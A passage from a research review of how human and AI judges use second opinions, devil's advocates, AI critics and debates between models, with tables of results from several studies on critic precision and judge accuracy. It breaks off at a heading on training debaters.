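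People who saw second opinions accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Both effects tended to grow as the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar in a second experiment with 516 people, whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI model. In two of the four conditions with second opinions, accuracy was lower than without them.

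More disagreement also meant worse advice in these experiments. If an AI is right on 75% of the reviews and a worker agrees with it on only 30%, the worker can be right on at most 55%. People who trusted such a second opinion could hardly have improved. Participants also seem to have worked very fast. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. A careful judge might have taken the second opinion as a reason to reread the review.

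In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong AI answers than similar people who didn't have that option, without rejecting more right ones. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The result suggests that people have some sense of when they need help, though those who ask may differ from those who don't.

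Lu's participants saw only a verdict. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati also gave participants reasons. They asked 178 people to distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI model gave its verdict on each of 20 reviews and was wrong on eight. In one condition, the model highlighted the words that supported its verdict. In another, people also saw a second model's opposite verdict, with its supporting words highlighted. People who saw both explanations accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong answers than people who saw only the first, but their accuracy was not significantly different.

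Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had simply become more distrustful, their accuracy would have fallen, but the drop would have been small. Suppose people followed the first model 15 percentage points less often on every review. They would lose 1.8 correct answers on the 12 reviews the model got right and gain 1.2 on the other eight, so their accuracy would drop by three points. With about 45 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed that.

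Getting the opposing evidence from a separate model seems to have mattered. When a single model highlighted evidence for and against its own verdict, people accepted more of its wrong answers than when the opposing evidence came with a second model's verdict (p = .009). Participants who saw two models also reported the least trust in the AI's suggestions. The official may therefore be less alert to errors when one assistant lists pros and cons than when two assistants disagree.

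People do not always become more cautious when advisers contradict each other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. They all saw an AI system's overall verdict, and half also saw one assessment based only on the photographs and another based only on the written specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed.

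| | Overall verdict only | Both assessments shown as well |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: followed a right verdict | 71% | 80% |
| Assessments agree: rejected a wrong verdict | 38% | 25% |
| Assessments disagree: followed a right verdict | 69% | 69% |
| Assessments disagree: rejected a wrong verdict | 46% | 47% |

Seeing the answers agree made people trust the system more, even when it was wrong, but visible disagreement had no effect. Perhaps the overall verdict reassured them that the matter was already settled. All three answers came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Outside this experiment, agreement is often a sign that an answer is right, so people may have applied a sensible habit where it didn't work.

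Lu and colleagues found the reverse. A disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the AI, and an agreeing one did not make them rely on it more. The reason is unclear, but one difference is that the second opinion in their study came from a separate adviser, and people had no guidance on how to resolve the conflict.

### An AI devil's advocate

A group that already has an AI adviser can add another AI system to argue against it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 groups, most with three people. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a deliberately flawed AI model that was right on a little over half the cases. GPT-3.5 challenged the model's advice in some groups and the majority's view in others. It either posted three critical questions at the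 start of the discussion or took part throughout.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that challenged the AI's advice throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than having none (p = .047). Accuracy improved by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points for decisions that are either right or wrong. Because the study tested four versions, a result this close to the significance threshold needs repeating. Challenging the group's majority had no clear effect on accuracy.

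Groups with the successful version also wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. But they rated their own performance lower than groups in the other conditions rated theirs, and they rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful. Being challenged seems to be unpleasant even when it helps, as with genuine and assigned dissent among people, so a developer who asked users which version they preferred might well remove the one that worked.

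### Was anyone overloaded?

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of an AI devil's advocate, includes a diagram of the hypothesis that a moderate challenge improves a group's decisions, while an excessive one overloads the group and makes its decisions worse. This is not one of the study's results. Tsuchiya and Baba also blame information overload for the poor results of three-to-two splits.

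Adding advisers could affect the official in three ways, and distinguishing them helps to test the claim. She might spend less time on each argument, feel less confident without judging any worse, or stop using the advice.

The attention model in the theory section depends on how much checking each objection gets, which none of these experiments measured. Lu and colleagues recorded total time, and people took longer when the second opinion often contradicted the AI than when it usually agreed or was absent. But the second opinion was a one-line verdict, so the extra time doesn't show how people divide their attention among long arguments. Tsuchiya and Baba report no reading times, and they made people identify each adviser's reasons before continuing, which prevented much of the skimming the model describes.

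Confidence is the best measured of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba measured it on a scale from 0 to 6, and it changed as follows when people read advice from a panel of five.

| How the advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 4.16 → 4.59 | 3.57 → 3.91 | 3.81 → 4.30 |
| 4 to 1 | 3.65 → 3.87 | 3.61 → 3.62 | 3.50 → 3.65 |
| 3 to 2 | 3.79 → 3.17 | 3.54 → 3.13 | 3.35 → 3.21 |

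Unanimous advice raised confidence on every task, and advice with one dissenter left it about the same. A three-to-two split significantly lowered confidence on the income and reoffending questions, where accuracy did not change significantly. Losing confidence is reasonable when the evidence is nearly balanced. In the first experiment by Lu and colleagues, however, people whose second opinions most often contradicted the AI became more confident in their correct answers, while their confidence in wrong answers did not change significantly.

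Giving up on advice is harder to identify, because a judge who keeps her answer may have considered the advice and rejected it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) offers one way to measure it, by treating advice-taking as two decisions, first whether to use the advice at all and then how far to move. Participants marked their answers on a sliding scale before and after advice from one source. In roughly half to two thirds of cases, they barely moved the slider. Ignoring advice is common even without disagreement among advisers, so a study of overload would have to show that it becomes more common as the number of advisers grows.

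No study has done this for panels of different sizes, but the confidence ratings give some indication. After three-to-two splits, people kept their own answer at least 70% of the time when the majority contradicted it. But their confidence fell on two of the three tasks, so they seem to have noticed the disagreement rather than ignored the panel altogether.

Ratings of effort and confusion do not show overload either. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people whether the AI's help had confused them, and the answers were much the same with one, three and five advisers. They asked only once, after all 50 questions, so the ratings could have missed confusion on the evenly split ones. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, groups with a devil's advocate reported no more mental demand, time pressure, effort or frustration than groups without one.

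Participants in some of those groups decided to ignore GPT-3.5 because it sometimes made the same point several times, not because it raised too many different arguments. Later designs try to prevent this repetition. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a separate component checks whether the devil's advocate is repeating itself. The instructions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) limit each challenge to 75 words and tell the model to stick to factual differences between the options.

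## AI critics: real flaws and false alarms

AI critics help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, but a critic that raises more objections usually raises more false ones too. In the most detailed experiment on when critics help, AI models were both the critics and the judges. A critic improved the verdicts when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Nearly all the improvement came from the first objection, and further argument brought no measurable improvement. There is less evidence on how well people check such objections.

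### Critics of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list as many flaws as they could in a summary of a story or article. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques by an AI model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

The researchers had writers plant a hidden flaw in some of the summaries and later judge which of the reported flaws were real.

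| | Without AI critiques | With eight AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were real | 73% | 71% |
| Real flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| False flaws reported per summary (implied) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The second row shows precision, the share of people's objections that are right. It hardly changed, but people reported more flaws in total, so they also reported more false ones. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though the number of serious flaws people found also rose.

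The critiques also lowered people's opinion of the summaries. For summaries written by the AI model, people found something to criticise 78% of the time with critiques and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may have been more accurate, but people may also have rated the summaries lower just because they saw a list of complaints.

### More bugs and more invented bugs

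McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on programs in which contractors had hidden subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug they added, so the researchers could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced programmers, who spent about fifty minutes reviewing each program.

It also invented bugs and raised nitpicks, small complaints that help nobody. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. At each of four steps, it makes the model quote another passage of code and comment on it, tries several versions of the comment, and continues with the two best drafts. This produces 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure chooses the one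 with the highest

score = predicted quality + b × number of passages quoted.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of b, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five comments. Higher values made the critiques more thorough but added more false and trivial objections. They could not say which value was best for training an AI system, because collecting a separate set of human ratings for each one was too expensive.

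When people worked with the critic, their critiques were about as thorough as the critic's own but had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. They were also more thorough than critiques by people working alone. People working with the critic started from its comments and often deleted some, but less often added their own. They therefore seem to have been most useful for removing bad comments.

The critic also found problems in answers that a person had already rated flawless. When it criticised such an answer, a second person who read the critique found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second reviewers without a critique found one in only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it criticised. For about three quarters of the critiques, the second person found nothing serious.

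### When an objection is worth raising

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. They deliberately made it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. An objection should be worth more than it costs:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F.

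Here p is the probability that the objection is right, S is the loss avoided by catching a real flaw, V is the effort of checking, and F is the further harm from a false alarm.

Suppose the official needs ten minutes to check an objection, a false alarm distracts her for another five, and catching a real flaw saves an hour. An objection is worth raising if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If the flaw is a spelling mistake that would waste only a minute, even a correct objection wastes her time. But a 1% chance of being right may be enough if the flaw would lead the council to build a barrier that is too low. So no single level of precision is best for every critic, or even for every objection by the same critic.

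The formula can justify using a critic that raises many false alarms when mistakes do serious harm. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a test with 91 known errors in published scientific papers. No model in the original 2025 results had a precision above 6.1%. At that precision, and with the same checking time, an objection would be worth raising only if an undetected flaw would waste about four hours or more. Those models are now old, but the calculation shows how much of a reader's time low precision can waste.

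Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when the critic's output goes to an automated training process, because a program does not lose patience. The formula also leaves out how a long list affects a reader's attention.

### Five pairs of critics and judges

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. The stronger model answered a problem, and a second copy of it acted as the critic and decided whether to agree. Both then argued for their positions in two rounds of statements. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer.

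The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a grid of colours. The researchers could check every answer automatically. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages two scores:

F1 for right answers = 2A / (2A + E)

F1 for wrong answers = 2R / (2R + E),

where A is the number of right answers the judge accepts, R is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and E is the total number of mistakes.

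In the pairing of two Qwen3.5 models, about 74 of every 100 answers were right and 26 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepted 70 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. After debate, it still accepted 70 of the right answers but only 9 of the wrong ones. With these rounded counts, accuracy rises from 80% to 87%. Macro-F1 rises more, from 0.69 to 0.82, because it weights right and wrong answers equally even though wrong answers are rarer.

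The next table shows all five pairings. The third column compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the answer, calculated from the error rates Elasky and colleagues report. The last two columns show how much the judge's macro-F1 improved. All differences are in percentage points.

| Debater and judge | Task | Critic's advantage over the judge | Gain from adding the critic's first statement to the bare answer | Gain of full debate over consultancy |
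|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 16 | 17.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 12 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The gain from the critic's first statement was close to the critic's advantage in every pairing, as one would expect if the judge mostly adopted the critic's view. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at recognising right answers than at producing them, but for debate to help, the critic also had to be better than this particular judge.

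The critics objected to 47% to 78% of the wrong answers, and 67% to 97% of their objections were justified. If the rules had forced them to object every time, like the critic in the earlier Bayesian example, only 26% to 40% of their objections would have been justified. False objections were rare on the logic puzzles, where anyone could compare a rule with several examples, and more common on code. In one case, a critic working through a correct program skipped a step and concluded that the program was wrong. When the other model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its mistake.

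### One objection checked and one dismissed

One programming task involved trees, which are sets of points that branch out from a single root. Each point has a subtree, made up of itself and everything below it. Given two numbers, n and s, the program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists.

The proposed program reported that no tree existed if s was less than n or above a certain maximum. But it should have rejected any s below 2n − 1, the smallest possible total of the subtree sizes. That total occurs when every other point is attached directly to the root, so the root's subtree has size n and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of size 1. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would try to build a tree with a total of 3.

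Without a critic, the judge worked through the task's sample inputs and one trivial case, found no mistake and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge recalculated it, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The critic's specific claim let the judge check a small calculation instead of solving the whole task.

The other case involved gpt-oss-120B and its weaker judge, gpt-oss-20B. For an input of n = 0, the correct output was 1. The program set a variable m to 1, doubled it while it was less than n, and printed 4 × m. With n = 0 the doubling never starts, so the program prints 4. The critic correctly objected that the program failed at n = 0, but wrongly said it would output 0.

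The judge could have settled this by following three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table stating that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These cases fit a broader pattern. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts to see how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked at least 88% of the time in both full debate and consultancy. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time after consultancy but 31% after debate, and the weakest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person has verified these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is large. Having a critic seems to have led this judge to summarise the two sides instead of testing their claims.

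The experiment cannot isolate the effect of checking less, because the judges that checked less also had critics no better than themselves. Even careful checking might have gained those judges little.

A judge can be much weaker than the critic and still check its objections. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from the critic even though it solved only 13% of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similarly, the official may be able to confirm that Annex F gives a higher flood peak even if they couldn't calculate one themselves.

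### Rebuttals and critiques of critiques

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that ended after the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the short and full debates led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems, with no significant difference in macro-F1. Rebuttals changed more of the weakest judge's verdicts. That judge switched from rejecting an answer to accepting it 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times, but its macro-F1 did not clearly improve.

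A single critique was also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair, a full debate cost nearly three times as much per problem as a debate without rebuttals. Rebuttals may still help train debaters, which this experiment did not test.

One experiment with people also found no clear benefit from longer chains of criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 people answer hard mathematics and English questions with help from AI models. At the first level, people saw two AI answers, and later levels added AI critiques of those answers, then critiques of the critiques.

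| Questions and AI model | No help | AI answers | Answers and critiques | Critiques of the critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three rows and lowered it in one, while adding the next level lowered it in three and raised it in one. Each percentage appears to come from 64 judgments, so a difference of three points is about two judgments. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because people's accuracy rose at each level when other people had written the answers and critiques. On easier mathematics questions, for example, it rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%.

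### When the judge improves

The critic helped much less when the judge already did well without one. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3. With the original judge and simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Macro-F1 after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four versions, so the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic.

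Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only five pairings, on problems with answers that a computer can check. They also note that a critic of a research plan may not be able to offer anything as decisive as an input that makes a program fail. Their judges were all AI models, so the results don't show whether people would check the objections.

### How people use AI critics

Developers act on many comments by AI code reviewers, but the rate varies greatly. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 52.7% of comments by the company's AI reviewer. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found lower rates for older tools on GitHub, where developers changed their code after 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid comments by people.

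*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three newer AI tools. Developers resolved about 71% of them, though a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the supposed flaw was a deliberate choice. Developers were most likely to resolve comments that included a specific code change, and less likely to resolve long or complex ones. This fits the idea that an objection should be easy to check, but people may also be tempted to accept an easy change without checking it.

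Experts can filter out some of a critic's mistakes. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose people did equally well with a critic whose objections were right 80% of the time. Of 100 objections, they would reject about nine false ones and eight real ones. About 87% of the remaining objections would be right, but a tenth of the real flaws the critic found would be lost.

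How an AI assistant presents its help also affects whether people catch its mistakes. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the forms of assistance that helped people most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. Another form raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used an AI assistant to review court judgments caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

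Even a critic that is often wrong can be useful if it finds enough important flaws. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the best human reviewer, but they were significant more often. Overall, 60% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the human reviewer's. The AI reviews also overlapped with one another much more than the human reviews did, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second person.

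Critics still miss flaws, so a lack of objections is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported incomplete comments more often than any other problem with AI reviews, and 54% said these occurred at least half the time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without objections as a guarantee of safety. If the official's critic has not read Annex F, it may approve the 4.1 metres too.

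## Experiments that set the level of disagreement between AI models

Researchers can turn disagreement between AI models up or down by changing a sentence in the models' instructions. In the first such experiments, models did well with frequent opposition on trick questions, where their first answer was usually wrong. They did best with very little opposition on medical exam questions, where their first answer was more often right. In newer experiments, instructions to disagree changed what models said to each other far more than what they concluded. All the judges were AI models, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about human judges.

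### Debating to agree and debating to win

Most of these experiments use multi-agent debate, in which models work together to reach a better answer. Typically, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and then either vote or let another copy choose the final answer. In the form of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, each side instead tries to persuade a judge who knows less than the debaters do.

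This difference affects what disagreement can achieve. A copy that sees the whole question could answer it alone, so its opponents can offer few new facts, and they may talk it out of a right answer. A judge who has not read the flood report needs the debaters to tell them what is in it. A simple alternative to multi-agent debate is self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer.

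### Two early curves

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three copies of GPT-3.5 different roles. One answered the question, another opposed that answer, and the third judged the debate, which lasted up to three rounds and could be ended by the judge after any of them. They designed the system for questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3, her average speed is 1.5 metres per second, not 2, because she spends more time going up. On 200 such questions, GPT-3.5 was right 26% of the time alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37% with debate.

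Liang and colleagues then varied the level of disagreement, using 200 Chinese sentences that contain an ambiguous word and are easy to translate too literally. They gave the debaters one of four instructions, ranging from agreeing on every point to disagreeing on every point. The debaters needed some disagreement to translate well, but they did not produce the best translations under the strongest instruction, when they disagreed 98.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that constant opposition makes debaters try to win instead of looking for the truth, but they did not test this.

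This looks like the inverted U found in some surveys of work teams, but it rests on four data points and one set of sentences, with no test of whether the final decline could be due to chance. The order of the two middle instructions is also doubtful. In one, the debaters were told to disagree on most points, while in the supposedly more combative one they were told only that they need not fully agree. So it is hard to tell how much disagreement was best.

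Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested the same system on other questions in *Should we be going MAD?*, again with GPT-3.5. Its best version got 58% of US medical licensing questions right, compared with 60% for the best version of a single model. Across all their question sets, the system's final answers were on average less accurate than the first debater's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second debater having to contradict the first even when the first was right.

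To soften the opposition, they added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X from 0 to 100. The instruction improved accuracy by about 15% on 376 medical questions. On the full set of medical questions, setting X to 90 took the system from the least accurate they had tested to the most accurate. That comparison is somewhat generous, because they chose the setting using the 376 questions, which came from the same set. The instruction improved a more cooperative debate system by only about 5% and hardly affected a third system. The 90% setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with another model, Mixtral.

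On 50 of the trick arithmetic questions from Liang and colleagues, more opposition instead gave better results. The two curves therefore agree fairly well once question type is taken into account. Opposition helped with questions designed to mislead and hurt with questions the model could often answer at the first attempt.

### When forced opposition pays

A simple calculation shows why the type of question matters so much. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p and an opponent always objects to it. The judge then corrects a wrong answer with probability c and abandons a right one with probability f. The opponent changes the judge's accuracy by

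(1 − p)c − pf.

Suppose c and f are both 30%, so the judge cannot tell good objections from bad ones. If the first answer is right 26% of the time, as on the trick questions, the opponent raises accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the first answer is right 60% of the time, the opponent lowers accuracy by 6 points. The objections are equally persuasive in both cases, but in the second there are more right answers for them to overturn.

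A better judge can benefit from opposition to a more accurate first answer. A judge who corrects 60% of wrong answers (c) and abandons 10% of right ones (f) gains accuracy from a constant opponent as long as the first answer is right less than 86% of the time. If the official's AI system is right 90% of the time, she gains accuracy only if she corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she abandons right ones.

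### Collaborative and adversarial debate

For *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the system from Liang and colleagues on 13 sets of questions and compared it with more cooperative methods. In the cooperative method included in the table below, three copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own. The table gives average accuracy on the seven sets without images.

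| Model | Single answer | Most common of five answers | Collaborative debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 61.1% |

Adversarial debate made all five models less accurate than giving a single answer. (The published average for GPT-4o mini is 60.1%, but the seven results average 61.1%.) Collaborative debate did better than a single answer, but beat taking the most common of five answers by at most 1.3 points. Most of its benefit could therefore come from making several attempts rather than from discussion.

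The size of the harm from adversarial debate is harder to interpret. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 75% to 41%, while that of InternLM3 8B, which was about as good at these problems alone, rose from 74% to 76%. If disagreement itself caused the drop, it should have hurt both models. Perhaps Qwen handled the debate format badly. The systems also differed in the number of debaters, the number of rounds and how they chose a final answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hostility.

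Li and colleagues read 100 cases in which debate systems failed. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced each other's mistakes. In another 17, a model had given the right answer during the debate but the system did not select it. An opposing model could help with the 65 cases if it noticed the shared mistake, but the 17 require a better way of choosing between answers.

### Disagreement before the debate begins

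In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) recorded how much models disagreed at the start instead of telling them to disagree. The models solved puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Each model in a team, usually of three, first decided each character's role. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and each model could revise its answers before a majority vote.

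Teams that started without a clear majority correctly identified about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles by the end than other teams did, after adjusting for initial accuracy and several other factors (p < .001). They also agreed less consistently during the debate. This seems to support the value of genuine disagreement, but two features of the experiment may explain part of the result. First, if three models each assign a character a different role, one of them must be right, because there are only three roles. Second, a stronger model, such as GPT-5, decided if a team still had no majority at the end, and teams that began divided may have received that help more often.

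Models that began in a wrong majority rarely corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34% of the time, but the weaker Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one team. When the majority was right, every model ended up right at least 97% of the time. Reversals of a wrong majority, though rare, contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change. A lone dissenter with the right answer may therefore be very valuable to a team whose members are too weak to recognise that answer.

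### More debaters and more rounds

The evidence on the number of debaters is mixed. When Liang and colleagues went from two debaters to three and then four, professional translators' average rating of the results fell from 3.69 to 3.58 and 3.49 out of 5. The debaters tended to forget what the others had said, and the judge had more text to work through. Li and colleagues conclude that more agents generally help in collaborative debate, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 53%, 56%, 53%, 57% and 57% with two, three, four, five and six copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and chance could explain most of that variation.

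Wu and colleagues also got better results with four models than with three. However, the fourth was the strongest model available, so its ability may have mattered more than the number of models.

Extra rounds of debate seldom helped. Wu and colleagues saw no significant benefit from a second pass through each puzzle, and in Li and colleagues' tests accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as rounds were added. In the translation experiment, forcing the debate to continue after the first round made the results worse. The results were best when the judge decided when to stop. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were weaker models supervising stronger ones, found no significant difference between one round and three. These debates were mostly about short questions, so this may not hold for disputes over long reports, where a debater might need several rounds to find and explain the evidence.

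### Changing the tone without changing minds

An instruction to disagree may affect only the wording of a debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separately measured what models said and what they concluded. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 survey questions about politics and society, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to test the other's position and not agree without a good reason, or no instruction about tone.

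The models expressed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. When no tone was specified, they did so in 65% to 92% of replies. But in every type of group, the models finished with their original answer more than 90% of the time.

Qian then forced disagreement at 300 points in debates between two models by privately instructing one of them to argue against the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The table compares how the debates continued with and without that instruction.

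| | Ordinary debate | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| First model strongly agreed with the message | 52% | 0% |
| Second model leaned toward disagreeing with the reply | 26% | 76% |
| Second model changed its own answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

Forced opposition made the exchange much more heated but changed only about four more answers in 300 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did lower one model's agreement with its own earlier statement. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen3.8-27B's agreement was 5.5 after forced opposition, compared with 6.3 after an ordinary reply.

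These questions have no right answers, so a model that kept its view did not necessarily make a mistake. Even so, the official could misread such a debate. If two systems argue fiercely about the flood barrier, she might conclude that the question is close, when a developer had told them to be hostile. She might also take polite agreement as confirmation, when the systems would have been polite anyway.

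Qian suggests that the models changed so little because they all had the same information, and recommends giving them different information or tools. Nobody has tested this with these models. The recommendation is consistent with the experiments on human groups, in which dissent helped people pool facts that no single member had in full, and with the story debates, in which opponents quoted different passages.

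### Assigned and genuine sides before an AI judge

Genuine disagreement between debaters could help a judge in two ways. The debaters might argue better for answers they actually gave, and the judge could skip questions on which they agree. Current experiments provide some evidence for the second benefit but hardly any for the first.

Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with open consultancy by reusing debates with assigned sides and checking which side matched the answer the same model gave when working alone. The debaters never chose a side, so the results cannot show whether a model argues differently for an answer it has chosen.

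Their results support the idea that debate helps most when the judge lacks information. On questions about a hidden text, three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone. On questions without a hidden text, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5, and it made both Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro probably did worse because it was the same model as the debaters and had little to learn from them.

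Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, held debates only where models really disagreed. Four AI models answered questions about pictures. Whenever two gave different answers, each defended its own for two rounds. The judge could not see the picture and relied on the models' descriptions and arguments. For each model, the table covers only the questions on which it disagreed with another model.

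| Model | Its own answer | Judge after questioning it as a consultant | Judge after its debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate looks most impressive in the first row, but Molmo-O was the weakest model, so any opponent was likely to be more accurate. The last row is a fairer test because it compares debate with Qwen, the strongest model, which a supervisor could simply trust instead. Debate improved on Qwen's own answers by 5.5 points, but questioning Qwen alone improved them by almost as much. The judge was also a much larger model than the debaters, so it may have contributed some of the reasoning.

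Adding a second debater had a clearer benefit for trust. Consultants' rates of convincing the judge were often much higher than their accuracy, whereas debaters' rates were roughly in line with theirs. But Adhikari and Lapata did not include debates with assigned sides, so they cannot show that genuine disagreement caused the difference.

Debating only when models disagree saves the judge time, but it misses the mistakes they share. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Molmo-O was right 70% of the time and Qwen 83%. If their errors were independent, both would give the same wrong answer to about 5% of the questions, and those questions would not be debated. Shared training would probably raise that share. A model assigned to argue against the agreed answer would at least look for a case against it.

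### Training debaters to win

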